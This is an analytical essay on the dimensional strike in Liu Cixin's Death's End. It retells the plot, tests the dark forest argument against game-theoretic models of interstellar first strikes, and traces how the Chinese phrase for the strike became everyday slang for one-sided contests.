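# The dimensional strike in Liu Cixin's Death's End as a parable of technological asymmetry

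## What happens in the novel

A dimensional strike (降维打击) is an attack that reduces the number of dimensions of the space its target lives in. The idea comes from *Death's End*, a Chinese science fiction novel in which an alien civilization destroys the Solar System with an object that looks like a slip of paper. The object collapses the three-dimensional space around the Sun, and everything in it, into a plane. Chinese speakers now use the phrase for any contest in which one side is no match for the other.

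Liu Cixin was born in 1963 and worked for years as an engineer at a power plant. *Death's End* is the last book of a trilogy. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Liu Cixin*, a magazine serialised *The Three-Body Problem* in 2006, and *The Dark Forest* and *Death's End* followed as books in 2008 and 2010. The English versions came out in 2014, 2015 and 2016, with Ken Liu translating the first and third and Joel Martinsen the second. In 2015, *The Three-Body Problem* became the first translated novel to win the Hugo Award. The dimensional strike rests on an idea from the second book, the dark forest. No civilization can be sure that another is harmless or will stay harmless, so each one keeps silent to avoid being found and destroys any other it detects.

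### The truce and the broadcast

The first aliens humanity meets are the Trisolarans. Their planet, four light-years away, has three suns and an unpredictable climate, and they want Earth instead. Their invasion fleet will take about four centuries to arrive. In *The Dark Forest*, a sociologist named Luo Ji works out why the universe is so quiet. He tests his answer by broadcasting the position of a star some fifty light-years away, and someone destroys the star.

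Luo Ji then threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris. This endangers both sides, since anyone who finds Trisolaris can also find Earth, its neighbour. *Death Immortalized*, a review in The New Inquiry, describes the truce that follows as mutually assured destruction on a galactic scale. The truce depends on one person, the Swordholder, who controls the transmitters. The Trisolarans must believe that the Swordholder is capable of using them.

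The Trisolarans believe Luo Ji would doom both worlds, and the truce lasts about six decades. In November 2270 he hands control of the transmitters to Cheng Xin, an aerospace engineer from the early twenty-first century who reached this era by hibernation. The Trisolarans attack at once, correctly betting that she will not doom both worlds. They destroy the transmitters on Earth and drive most of humanity into Australia.

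One transmitter, aboard the starship Gravity, is out of their reach. Gravity had left years earlier to hunt down Blue Space, a fugitive human warship, accompanied by two Trisolaran probes. Blue Space's crew have found a stray region of four-dimensional space, and they use it to disable the probes and take over Gravity. Believing Earth lost, the two crews send the broadcast. The Trisolaran fleet turns away from the Solar System, which is now likely to be attacked too. According to the timeline on the fan-maintained Three-Body Problem Wiki, Trisolaris is destroyed three years and ten months after the broadcast, when a photoid, a small projectile moving at nearly the speed of light, hits one of its three suns. Astronomers on Earth see the explosion about four years later, when its light arrives.

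### Three defences

By now humanity has seen photoids destroy two stars in dark forest strikes, and it expects the Sun to be destroyed the same way. Yun Tianming, an old classmate of Cheng Xin's, offers advice on how to survive. An intelligence agency once launched his frozen brain toward the Trisolaran fleet, and the Trisolarans have rebuilt his body. They let him talk to Cheng Xin under surveillance, so he hides his advice in fairy tales. In the tales, magic soap calms a sea of ravenous fish and leaves a long wake of foam, and a court painter named Needle-Eye gets rid of people by painting them, after which they exist only in the picture. Experts on Earth work out that the soap stands for travel at light speed and that another part of the message concerns slowing light down, but they fail to decode the painter.

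Humanity responds with three plans. The Bunker Project is meant to let people survive the explosion of the Sun. A giant planet shields whatever lies in its shadow, so humans build cities in space behind Jupiter and the other giants. The novel's table of eras dates the Bunker Era from 2333 to 2400. When Cheng Xin tours the cities in the era's eleventh year, all but one of those she visits lie behind a planet. The project needs no new physics, and humanity completes it.

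Another plan is to escape in ships with a curvature drive, which bends the space around the vessel and could bring it to the speed of light. However, the drive leaves a lasting trail, and when astronomers find one near Trisolaris, it becomes clear that a departing ship would reveal its home to hostile civilizations. Escape is already unpopular because few people could get a place on board. Accounts of the novel differ on which reason matters more in the ban that follows, but both may have contributed.

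Thomas Wade, the former head of the agency that launched Yun Tianming's brain, continues the research anyway. He runs it through Cheng Xin's company while she hibernates, and he has promised to stop if she ever tells him to. According to the chapter summaries in SuperSummary's study guide, *Death's End*, the research ends in a standoff with the government. Wade's laboratory has just moved a strand of Cheng Xin's hair across a room at light speed. Government warships are blockading his city, and he means to use his soldiers' antimatter bullets, some already planted in other cities, to force the government to back down. Cheng Xin, horrified, tells him to disarm. He keeps his promise, and the government executes him.

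The remaining plan is a black domain. A passage of the novel copied into the online reading notes *Deaths End* explains the principle. A spacecraft from Earth must exceed 16.7 kilometres per second to leave the Solar System. If the speed of light within the system fell below that figure, nothing could leave, because nothing travels faster than light. The inhabitants would be trapped but safe, because outside observers could tell that they would never threaten anyone. The Trisolarans let slip that some kind of "safety notice" like this exists. But human scientists do not know how to slow light over a whole planetary system. They inject a microscopic black hole into Leda, a small moon of Jupiter, and study it for some years. The chief scientist drifts too close and falls in, and the programme fails.

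### The strike

The book now moves to Singer, a low-ranking alien aboard a craft his people call a seed. His job is to review the positions of inhabited star systems, decide which are real or potential threats, and destroy those. His people call this cleansing. Reviewing the trilogy in *Even what doesn’t happen is epic*, Richardson (2018) remarks that such civilizations "see it as a cleaning job". Their rule is "Hide yourself well; cleanse well."

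Singer discovers Earth through Trisolaris. He picks out the Trisolaran system for cleansing and finds that someone has already destroyed one of its suns. This does not trouble him, and he recalls a saying of his superior, the Elder, which the blog review *deaths end by cixin liu* (2024) quotes as "no matter how fast you are, someone will be faster". He can see why the other party hurried. Trisolaris is surrounded by "slow fog", space in which light travels below its normal speed, and only an advanced civilization can make it. Singer then goes through old messages between Trisolaris and a nearby star and finds a second civilization, which has never tried to hide. Slow fog around the Sun would have signalled that this civilization was harmless, and he wonders why there is none. A civilization that neither hides nor shuts itself in may expand one day, so he decides to cleanse this system too.

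Singer would usually destroy the star with a photoid, but he notices that things behind the Solar System's giant planets could survive. The Bunker Project relies on this. He asks the Elder for a dual-vector foil (二向箔) instead, and the Elder lets him have it. Singer launches it and goes on with his work.

Humans observe the launch when their instruments detect an alien craft releasing a small object as it passes about a light-year from the Sun. Singer's chapter is set in the sixty-seventh year of the Bunker Era, but the sighting takes place in the sixty-sixth, so the Three-Body Problem Wiki counts two foils from two attackers. SuperSummary treats both scenes as a single attack. This reading is simpler, and nothing later in the plot requires a second foil.

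This object slows down, whereas a photoid would come in at nearly the speed of light. Two ships, Revelation and Alaska, go out to meet it and find what looks like a sheet of paper, white and softly glowing. Nothing can touch it, because it passes through every solid object. *Deciphering Yun Tianming’s dark forest fairy tales in Cixin Liu’s ‘Death’s End’*, an essay on the coded message, describes the foil as a piece of two-dimensional space packaged as a weapon. The crew of Revelation position their ship so that the foil hovers inside the laboratory, and many who study it take it for a curiosity. Those who remember the Trisolaran war are warier. "Weakness and ignorance are not barriers to survival," one of them warns. "But arrogance is." Centuries earlier the human fleet had gone out to admire a beautiful, drop-shaped Trisolaran probe, which then destroyed the fleet.

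Bai Ice, a scientist on board, dreams that he is driving across a desert whose sand is sinking toward the middle faster than he can get away. He wakes and urges the crew to move away. Fifty hours later the foil vanishes. An hour after that, a small craft that Revelation had left behind falls into a plane that was not there before, and its crew of two are flattened and die. Revelation runs its engines at full power but cannot pull free. Before it falls in, its crew send the rest of humanity their measurements and explain what Needle-Eye's paintings meant, which they had finally understood.

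The plane then grows, and the space around it keeps falling in. Matter that falls in loses its third dimension and spreads across the other two, so a flattened body is far wider than the solid one was, with its inner parts visible in minute detail. Where the Sun touches the plane, a disc appears and widens until it is broader than the part of the Sun still above it. Neptune and Saturn fall in early. The space cities also fall, and the planets in front of them give no shelter because they are falling too. When Earth falls in, its water freezes into gigantic snowflakes.

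Cheng Xin and her companion, an astronomer known as AA, see most of this from Pluto. The government has woken them and sent them to a museum there, where the elderly Luo Ji is caretaker. Their task is to scatter paintings and other relics in space, so that the flattened objects will be visible to any later visitor.

The plane must spread much more slowly than light, though its speed is easy to misjudge because the speed of light also matters elsewhere in the story. According to the Three-Body Problem Wiki, the whole solar system collapses within a few days, which fits what the characters manage to do. Light travels from the Sun to Pluto in about five and a half hours, but Cheng Xin has time to wake up, fly to Pluto, load the relics and watch the planets collapse one after another. No one could watch the front advance if it moved as fast as the light carrying its image.

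Ordinary ships still cannot escape. Revelation's crew measured the escape velocity, the speed a ship needs to get free of the plane's pull. It is the speed of light, roughly 300,000 kilometres per second, compared with about 11 kilometres per second for a rocket leaving Earth. A head start can only delay a slower ship's end. Many crowded ships fly past Pluto in those last days, but the plane draws all of them back.

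One ship, Halo, can escape at light speed. Luo Ji reveals that Wade's people went back to work in secret on Mercury after his death, and that Halo, in which Cheng Xin and AA arrived, carries one of the few curvature engines they finished. He says the researchers also learned that light travels more slowly in the trail of a curvature drive, so the trails of many ships leaving the Solar System could together have wrapped it in a black domain. Cheng Xin realises that the drive humanity banned would have provided both a means of escape and a protective black domain, and that her order to Wade helped deprive humanity of them. Luo Ji stays on Pluto, and the two women leave at light speed.

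### The lost dimensions

Near light speed, time on board almost stops, so a voyage that lasts only days for Cheng Xin and AA takes 286 years by outside clocks. It ends at a star that Yun Tianming once bought for Cheng Xin. There they meet Guan Yifan, a scientist from Gravity, whose crew and that of Blue Space have settled other worlds. He explains that the foil is a dimensional weapon, a kind that great civilizations regularly use in their wars with one another. Dark forest strikes like the one on the Sun are minor incidents compared with those wars. The universe began with ten dimensions, but a collapse keeps spreading beyond its target, so each such weapon has permanently reduced the number of dimensions in some part of space. Most of what is left has three dimensions, and parts of it already have two.

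The four-dimensional region that Blue Space found was a remnant of an earlier state. Guan Yifan had explored it and spoken there with the Ring, an artificial intelligence inside a tomb left by an extinct four-dimensional people. In a published dialogue about the novel, McCombs and Springer point out that the Ring's end, when it decays into three-dimensional space in a huge burst of energy, foreshadows what will happen to the Solar System.

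Living things can survive the loss of a dimension only if they have already remade themselves to live without it. This bears on a question Singer asks the Elder after launching the foil. Singer's people are also at war, with a "fringe world" of their own, and he asks what the war has done to their home. The Elder does not answer, and Singer takes the silence for a yes. SuperSummary reads this as confirmation that the home world has already collapsed into two dimensions. According to the wiki's timeline, the home world is losing the war and "prepares for two-dimensionalization". Preparation makes more sense, because a people who did not adapt first would die in the collapse like everyone else.

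Guan Yifan also describes the Zero-Homers, a group that wants to speed up the process. They hope to reduce the universe to zero dimensions, a single point, because they believe it would then begin again with all ten.

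## Does the dark forest argument justify the strike?

Singer applies his people's rule of cleansing without arguing for it. Readers know the dark forest argument behind the rule from Luo Ji, who starts with two axioms from the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie: survival is a civilization's primary need, and civilizations keep growing while the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same. He adds the "chain of suspicion" and the "technological explosion" to these axioms. He concludes, as Zhang (2024) recounts in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, that every civilization is like a hunter with a gun in a dark forest, who must stay hidden and shoot at the first sign of other life.

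The dark forest argument defends both hiding and shooting, but only the case for shooting could justify the strike on the Solar System, and that case is much harder to defend. In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) models the argument as a game and verifies the mathematics with the proof checker Lean. In this game, hiding is the better choice as long as some civilizations are hostile and broadcasting makes discovery more likely, because extinction is so great a loss that even a slightly higher risk of it outweighs anything a civilization could gain from contact. The case for shooting needs more premises, including that a strike takes few resources and is safe for the attacker. People who retell the argument usually leave that premise out.

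### Survival and finite matter

Ou reads the first axiom strictly, to mean that a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it does not. Actual societies may not have this preference. Zhang points out that even in *The Dark Forest*, humanity drops the axiom for a while. After an era of militarism and depopulation, new governments put humanism ahead of the continuation of civilization. The natural reply is that civilizations with other priorities tend to die out. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, holds that survival is the only aim one can assume in agents that have survived.

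But even under the strict form of the axiom, where a civilization cares only about survival, it should shoot only if that makes it safer.

The second axiom gives civilizations a motive to attack, since growing neighbours will eventually want the same matter. But Ou shows by counterexample that the two axioms together do not imply a strike. Peace could hold if civilizations could verify each other's intentions, if some greater power punished those who broke treaties, or if defences were strong enough to make strikes fail. It could also hold between neighbours close enough to deal with each other often, because each would lose the benefits of future peace by attacking. Finite matter plays no part in Ou's calculations. Competition for it probably makes hostility more common, but the case for a strike also depends on the other premises.

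### The chain of suspicion

Civilization A cannot tell whether civilization B is benevolent, whether B thinks A is benevolent, whether B thinks that A thinks B is benevolent, and so on. Two peaceful civilizations may therefore each worry that the other will attack out of fear. This is a Hobbesian trap, in which fear leads two parties to attack each other although neither wants a war.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, explain why talking might not help. People can learn an unknown language by interacting with its speakers in a shared setting, where they can see what the words refer to. A radio signal from another star comes without a shared setting, and replies take too long for real interaction, so neither side could understand the other's assurances. Fear may then push both toward the "risk-dominant" choice, which is the better one if a player thinks the other side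 is as likely to attack as not. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated existential risk and that the location of an alien civilization would be dangerous information to spread. They do not go as far as Luo Ji, though. Dam quotes their remark that the conclusion that humanity ought to strike first "might be premature".

A shared language would not fully solve the problem either, because an assurance of peace is weak evidence of peaceful intent if a hostile commander would send the same one. In *The Dark Forest*, five human warships are alone in deep space after the Trisolaran probe has destroyed the rest of the fleet. Their crews can talk to each other, but their commanders decide that each ship's best chance of survival is to destroy the others. One ship fires seconds before another was going to.

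Ou shows that fear does not necessarily build with each link in the chain to the point where an attack is certain. Suppose two civilizations have found each other and a strike succeeds with probability q. A failed strike reveals the attacker, and the target's return strike also succeeds with probability q. If the resources a strike uses are negligible compared with the loss from extinction, striking is better than waiting only when the probability that the other side will strike is above 1 − q.

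If strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, a peaceful civilization will strike only when the danger of being attacked is above 30 per cent. If one civilization in ten attacks no matter what, the danger is 10 per cent, so a peaceful civilization waits. It can work out that other peaceful civilizations will also wait, so its estimate stays at 10 per cent and the chain of suspicion stops. If four in ten were hostile, the danger would be above the threshold from the start and everyone would strike.

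But the peace in the first case is fragile. Mutual attack is also stable, because a civilization that expects a strike does better by striking first. Striking is also risk-dominant. A civilization that thinks its peaceful neighbours are as likely to fire as not faces a total danger of 55 per cent, well above 30 per cent. So suspicion can make a first strike the safer choice, but only when strikes usually succeed.

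The novel also offers a way out of the chain of suspicion. It is what economists call a costly signal, an act that proves something about the sender because others would not accept the loss it involves. In Ou's model, such a signal separates the harmless from the hostile if a harmless civilization loses no more by sending it than trust is worth, and a hostile one loses at least that much. The black domain fits this condition well, because a peaceful civilization might accept never leaving home, while a conqueror would lose everything it wanted.

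Anyone who can make a black domain can therefore prove that they are harmless, which contradicts the premise that intentions are unknowable. Singer treats the absence of this signal as evidence of danger. In Ou's model that inference is sound, because every harmless civilization can send the signal. Humanity could not, but Singer cannot tell a civilization that does not know how to slow light from one that does not want to.

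### The technological explosion

Luo Ji argues that a strong civilization has reason to fear a weak one because progress can be explosive. News from another star is years or centuries old when it arrives, and in that time a backward civilization may have overtaken the one watching it.

How much this matters depends on how large technological leaps can be. Ou proves that if they can be any size, a backward civilization always has some chance of reaching any given level. If their size is limited, a large enough lead is safe, however erratic progress is. Human history has had periods of acceleration but no instant jump across several orders of magnitude, though one civilization is a very small sample. The premise also requires the newcomer to be willing to attack once it can. Ou builds this into the model and acknowledges that it is an interpretation, since the idea of an explosion doesn't imply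 it.

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulated a strong civilization that might soon fall behind a weaker one. Being destroyed counted as a loss of 1, and attacking carried a penalty of either 0 or 0.1, which mainly represented moral reluctance. With no penalty, the strong civilization always attacked. With a penalty of 0.1, it never attacked if it took its rival to be rational and equally reluctant. When each side instead saw a 50 per cent chance that the other felt no reluctance, a strong civilization that was fairly sure of being overtaken attacked in up to about 23 per cent of trials. The margin of error was almost 25 percentage points, so this is weak evidence about how often uncertainty leads to war, though the result for attacks without a penalty is much clearer.

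Attacks in this simulation land instantly and always destroy a weaker target. Over real interstellar distances, an attack takes time to arrive, so the target's technological explosion also threatens the attacker. Kuusela and Roy summarise a 2013 paper in which Janne Korhonen argued that a target might be stronger than its attacker by the time the attack arrives, and that an incomplete attack would leave survivors who want revenge. The faster a young civilization could grow, the more reason there is to strike it and the less certain it is that the strike will work. Liu avoids this problem by giving the attackers a weapon that hardly anyone can escape.

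### The price of a strike

Much of the argument depends on what a civilization loses by striking. In one of Ou's simulations, civilizations appear at random, grow at different rates and use the game's formulas to decide what to do. Those that were not hostile by nature struck 68 per cent of the civilizations they found that were at least five times smaller, 1 per cent of their equals and none that were larger. Removing all hostile civilizations made almost no difference, but removing sudden technological leaps halved the overall rate of first strikes, from 36 to 18 per cent.

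This looks much like the universe in which Singer works, where the powerful routinely remove the weak. But a strike in the simulation cost only 0.0005 of the loss from extinction. When Ou raised the cost to 0.05, the share of discoveries that led to a first strike fell to 1 per cent.

Whether a strike makes the attacker safer also matters. In another simulation, civilizations inherited a tendency to strike or not to strike, and the survivors' offspring replaced the dead. Striking nearly died out at settings where it would be risk-dominant between two civilizations that had found each other. Most victims had never noticed their attacker, so destroying them removed little danger, while failed or visible strikes exposed the attacker. Striking persisted only when hostile civilizations were common, 95 per cent of strikes succeeded and no outsider could see them. These are toy universes, as Ou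 stresses, and their results differ on how common strikes would be, but in both, striking becomes rarer when others can see it.

### Unseen witnesses

Korhonen's main objection concerns these outsiders. An attacker has to identify its target correctly, hit it, destroy it completely and escape a reply from civilizations it may not have detected. Dam quotes the formula, which multiplies the four probabilities and subtracts the result from 1 to give the chance of punishment. If the attacker is 95 per cent certain on each point, as Korhonen supposes, all four hold only about 81 per cent of the time, which leaves a 19 per cent chance of punishment for an unprovoked attack.

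Chao Yu made a similar point in 2015 with Liu's own image. A hunter who shoots a child in the forest may bring other, better hunters after him. Yu therefore revises the rule to say that a civilization should hide and keep contact to a minimum, but should not try to eliminate what it finds. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* likewise notes that someone who attacks first in a world without government marks himself out as especially dangerous, which gives others reason to get rid of him first.

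Jebari and Asker (2024) are more hopeful in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. They argue that if humanity found one civilization nearby, there would probably be many more that it had not found. Since none of them has attacked, something may be preventing attacks, and if humanity and its neighbor both assume this, they can avoid the trap. The argument's weak point is that it leaves open what prevents the attacks. Perhaps nobody has attacked humanity because nobody has noticed it. This is the situation in Liu's trilogy, where many undetected civilizations do exist and their presence makes a broadcast deadly.

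Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, turn the plot into several games, including a survival game, a deterrence game, a first contact game and a "big bang" game. Dam goes through most of them. In the survival game, Earth and Trisolaris know that others may be watching, and each does better by hiding, whatever the other does. The deterrence game models Luo Ji's truce. Another game concerns who will destroy a planet whose position has become known. Everyone wants it destroyed but would prefer that someone else do it. As the number of potential attackers grows, the probability that at least one of them fires approaches 1 − c/v, where c is what an attacker loses by firing and v is what each gains from the planet's removal. If the loss is a hundredth of the gain, the probability approaches 99 per cent.

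This fits the novel well, since Singer finds that someone has already destroyed Trisolaris. However, attacks in this game are anonymous, and the unseen civilizations that can destroy anyone who reveals a position never punish an attacker.

### Dam's example

Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, asks how much these unseen parties can matter when no civilization can know that its list of neighbours is complete. In Dam's model, a civilization V has found a neighbour U and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. V wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. In Dam's example, V knows that U will attack in every step after the first. Each attack by U kills V with probability 0.9​9, and V's strike kills U with probability 0.9. In each step, V also has a 0.1 probability of dying from some other cause.

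Over three steps, V is certain to be alive at the first and has a 0.9 chance of reaching the second. If V does nothing, it must then survive U's attack, so its chance of reaching the third is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The expected number of steps V reaches is the sum of these chances, 1.91. If V strikes, it has probably killed U before the attack, so its chance of reaching the third step is about 0.73 and the expected number is 2.63. Striking therefore gains V about 0.72 steps on average, as long as nobody else acts.

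Now suppose there is a third party that V has not seen. In the worst case for a striker, this party kills U at the outset, which makes V's strike pointless, then attacks V if V struck and protects V if V did neither. Doing neither now yields nearly 2.8 steps and striking only about 1.9, so V loses up to 0.9 steps by striking. If V gives this case a probability w, striking remains better while 0.722 × (1 − w) is more than 0.9 × w, which is true when w is below 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445.

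V has no evidence about what unseen parties would do, so Dam asks when striking is better under every belief V might have about them. This is so only while V puts the chance that any of them acts at 0.445 or less. The limit changes with the number of later steps V cares about:

| Later steps | Limit | Limit if unseen parties never help V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
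| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The middle column falls steeply because V might receive help. Killing U gains V only about 7.3 steps, however far ahead V looks, because something else will probably kill V before long. A protector could keep V alive almost indefinitely, a gain of up to 179 steps across the two hundred that follow. Readers of the trilogy may find such protectors implausible, and Dam does not explain why anyone would help, but the limit stays below one half even without them.

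The striker's limit is higher if any unseen parties are far away. Over six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if none of them is near enough to reply before the fifth step. But V can never rule out having missed someone close by.

These limits do not amount to a case for restraint. Above 0.445, some beliefs favour another course, but others still favour striking. A civilization that expected unseen parties to behave the same way whatever it did could strike with good reason. Dam also constructs a case in which being seen protects the striker. The strike draws an attack from a weak enemy. A strong enemy, which has only one shot, then thinks V may already be gone and fires at someone else. V can then expect 4.87 steps out of seven, against 1.97 if it had done neither. The limits also do not apply when V knows that every other course would be fatal. Dam recommends no course, and a policy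 of peace that rests only on facts about the neighbour has the same kind of limit.

### What Singer needs

Singer strikes because humanity could undergo a technological explosion, and he assumes it would use its new strength at the expense of others. The chain of suspicion hardly affects his decision. Humanity does not know that he exists and could not hurt him if it did, so he has no reason to expect it to attack him out of fear. His situation is therefore not a Hobbesian trap, which requires two parties that fear each other.

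That is a much weaker case than Dam's known aggressor. Suppose Singer thought there was a one in ten chance that humanity was such an aggressor, and that otherwise it was harmless. The expected gain from striking, over two later steps, would shrink from 0.722 to 0.072, and Dam's formula would put the limit at about 0.07. He could ignore what an unseen party might do only if he were more than 90 per cent sure that none would act. The exception for fatal alternatives does not cover him either, since nothing he has seen suggests that sparing the Solar System would destroy his people.

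Singer's decision depends on the premise that striking is easy and safe, which Liu grants him. He only has to ask for the foil, firing it from a moving craft presumably does not reveal his home, and no one comes after him, although even humans see the launch. Under those conditions, a small suspicion is enough reason to strike, as it was for the strong civilizations in the simulations. It is less clear that the foil meets those conditions, because the collapse it starts spreads beyond its target.

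## What kind of asymmetry the strike shows

A technological asymmetry is a gap in technology so wide that the weaker side can neither resist nor foresee what the stronger side does. A large enough bomb could show such a gap, but the dimensional strike shows a more specific kind, with four features. The collapse caused by the foil spreads beyond its target and changes the conditions everyone lives under. The foil defeats a defence built against the last known weapon. It requires so little of the attacker that a minor worker can use it, and it leaves the target no chance to try another defence.

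### Four features

A photoid destroys a star by hitting it, whereas the foil acts on the space that objects occupy. The blog From the New World describes it as a weapon that uses the laws of physics themselves. Ordinary defences depend on those laws staying the same, so a shield, for example, is no help when the space around it is collapsing. Almost any three-dimensional visitor to the region, including one of Singer's own people, would die in the same way as the humans there.

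The Bunker Project was a reasonable defence on the evidence, because the attackers in both earlier strikes had used photoids. But an attacker picks a weapon to suit the target, so strikes on other systems were little guide to how someone would attack the Solar System. Singer says, "I need a dual-vector foil for cleansing" (Goodreads, *Death's End Quotes*), asking for a stronger weapon because of the same planets humanity was relying on to survive.

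Yun Tianming had warned of such a weapon in his tale of the painter, so humanity could in principle have foreseen it. In his review of the trilogy, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the riddle is obvious to anyone who knows that space can lose a dimension, but very hard otherwise. The tale also includes an umbrella that protects against the painter as long as it spins. Mowshowitz guesses that it stands for light-speed engines in continuous use, but admits that the guess does not quite fit.

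For Singer, a low-ranking worker, destroying the Solar System is routine. *Deciphering Yun Tianming’s dark forest fairy tales in Cixin Liu’s ‘Death’s End’* calls the destruction "terrifyingly casual", and Berard (2018), in *The Dark Forest and Its Discontents*, writes that the aliens decide to "tidy it up". Singer must ask the Elder for the foil, but nobody has to mobilise a fleet or risk a life.

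By the time Revelation's crew explain the foil to the rest of humanity, the knowledge is useless. The government repeals the laws against escape, but the ban has left almost no ships fast enough to get away. Humanity survives elsewhere only because Halo, Gravity and Blue Space already existed when the foil arrived. People usually learn to defend themselves against a new weapon by surviving its first use, but they can't do that with the foil.

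### The battle with the droplet

About two centuries before the strike, humanity lost a battle that looks similar at first. A single Trisolaran probe, called the droplet for its shape, arrived ahead of the invasion fleet. Deng and Chen (2025) point out in *Semantic Consistency in English Translation of Technological Terminology in The Three-Body Trilogy* that the word does not suggest advanced technology, so readers only gradually learn what the object can do. Humanity also underestimated the probe. Its warships could reach 15 per cent of the speed of light, against 10 per cent for the Trisolaran fleet, and almost everyone expected to win. The ships gathered in close formation to meet the probe, while the continents argued over whose ships would have the place of honour.

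The droplet rammed the ships and destroyed nearly all of them. It was made of extremely dense matter held together by the strong nuclear force, which also binds atomic nuclei, and no human weapon could damage it.

This is a huge gap, but both sides fight in the same space and under the same physical laws. The droplet is faster and harder than a warship, much as a warship is faster and harder than a canoe. The Trisolarans evidently thought that humanity could close the gap, because they had sent sophons, protons turned into tiny computers, to spoil the results of particle accelerators on Earth and hold back physics until the invasion fleet arrived.

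The battle shares some features with the dimensional strike. Humanity had prepared for the wrong weapon, and the Trisolarans won with one small craft. But the droplet did not destroy Earth, so humanity had a second chance even after the worst defeat in its history. The droplet then blocked the Sun, which humans had used to amplify their broadcasts, and the Trisolarans let Luo Ji work on what looked like an early warning system. They saw no point in his work and concluded that he was harmless. Mowshowitz thinks they should have concluded the opposite, since an enemy who does something inexplicable probably has a reason. The system turned out to be the transmitter behind Luo Ji's threat, which won humanity the truce.

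### The everyday phrase

The novel came out in 2010, and its vocabulary seems to have reached the Chinese business press by about 2014. An article on the news site Huanqiu uses the trilogy's terms to describe the rivalry between the search company Baidu and the browser maker UC up to April of that year. It compares the difference in size between the companies to the gap between Trisolaris and Earth, but the rivalry it describes is one of mutual deterrence, like Luo Ji's truce rather than a dimensional strike. At the peak, as much as 70 per cent of Baidu's mobile traffic reportedly came through UC, which relied on Baidu for money and resources, so neither could safely move against the other.

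The phrase 降维打击 was common by about the spring of 2021. Shine's *Buzzword*, a column that explains Chinese expressions in English, described it then as widely used online for one-sided contests, especially in competitive sport and business.

One of the column's examples, online retail, comes fairly close to the novel. Online shops took a large share of the market from physical ones because they saved on rent. A good location had protected a shop from rivals down the street, but it was little use against a competitor with no premises. Online selling also changed the conditions of trade for every retailer. But an online business takes years of investment to build, so a minor employee couldn't do it in an afternoon. And the physical shops lost their customers gradually, which gave them time to open their own websites.

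The other example is a match between a national team and a school team. Both teams play by the same rules on the same field. The school team loses because its players are much worse, not because its tactics are out of date. Perhaps the national team could win with its reserves, which would be a little like giving the job to Singer, but the school team can play again next week. Of the four features, the match has only the ease of the victory. It has more in common with the droplet's victory than with the foil's.

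*思維解密*, an essay in Chinese written after Netflix adapted the trilogy, explains that people now take 維, "dimension", to mean a rank or level and use "dimensional strike" for a hopeless mismatch, such as ants against a human or Stone Age weapons against Iron Man's armour. In the novel, 降維 means removing dimensions. Data analysts use the same word for summarising data with fewer numbers, such as replacing a room's length and width with its area. The essay applies this idea of reduction to schools that choose students by exam marks alone, though it accepts that schools with few places may have no better method. The exam is closer to the foil than the sports match is, because it changes which of a student's qualities count.

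### Higher and lower dimensions

Singer's people and humanity both live in three dimensions when he launches the foil at the Solar System, so the strike does not fit the popular picture of a higher dimension crushing a lower one. That picture also conflicts with what the explorers from Blue Space and Gravity learn from the Ring, the artificial intelligence in the four-dimensional tomb. According to the Ring, civilizations of higher and lower dimension have no reason to deal with each other, because the lower one has nothing that the higher one needs or has cause to fear.

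One episode matches the popular picture, and in it the humans have the advantage. Someone looking down at a circle on a sheet of paper can touch the inside without crossing the line. Similarly, someone in four-dimensional space can reach inside a closed three-dimensional object without breaking its surface. Blue Space's crew use this to disable the two droplets following them, although no human weapon could have pierced the shells. The crew have a reason to deal with the lower dimension because they come from it and their enemies are still there.

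### Whether the foil makes sense

Mowshowitz objects that the foil is a bad weapon even for an attacker who accepts the dark forest argument. If the target has light-speed ships, its inhabitants can escape and try again elsewhere. If it has none, the attacker hardly needs so large a weapon. Either way, the collapse keeps spreading and ruins the attacker's own space. He doubts that a young civilization with primitive broadcasting equipment could be more dangerous than this collapse. By his count, such weapons have already removed at least six dimensions from the universe and destroyed almost everything of value in it. He suggests that civilizations this afraid of newcomers should keep a probe in every system and deal with developing life early, using weapons that leave the matter usable.

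Singer can defend the dimensional strike against the charge of overkill, because a photoid might leave survivors behind the giant planets. He also has some reason to think that few ships will escape, because a curvature drive leaves slow fog in its wake and he has seen none around the Sun. Light-speed ships have therefore probably not been leaving the Solar System, though some could be waiting there. One such ship, Halo, does escape with two people on board, but that is a small failure from his point of view.

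Singer's reasoning does not cover the damage to his own space. Some users of dimensional weapons avoid that damage by leaving first. The Ring, describing how its four-dimensional world was lost, says in another line quoted on Goodreads that "the fish responsible for drying the sea are not here." Singer's people, who are preparing to live in two dimensions, may have to do the same. If so, they will lose little by flattening another system, but only because they have already accepted losing a dimension at home.

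Some readers think the trilogy is about this waste. They connect it with Moloch, the name that the blogger Scott Alexander gave in 2014 to competition that drives everyone to sacrifice something they all value. Suppose a hundred civilizations share a region of space, and each use of a foil benefits the user by 1 and does 20 in damage, spread evenly among them. The user bears only 0.2 of the damage, so firing is worthwhile. But if all one hundred fire, each gains 1 and loses 20. This can happen without anyone miscalculating, so the harm to the attackers' own space need not be a plot hole.

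Mowshowitz would still ask why the novel's civilizations do not make an agreement, starting with a ban on dimensional weapons. On Earth, too, life expands, resources are finite and attack is easier than defence, yet people mostly do not live as if in a dark forest. The aliens can also communicate. Near the end, Cheng Xin and Guan Yifan take refuge in a small artificial universe, where they receive a request for everyone in such refuges to return the matter they have taken, because the main universe cannot collapse and begin again without it. They return most of theirs, but readers never learn whether enough others do. A ban on dimensional weapons would probably be harder to maintain, since someone like Singer can break it anonymously.

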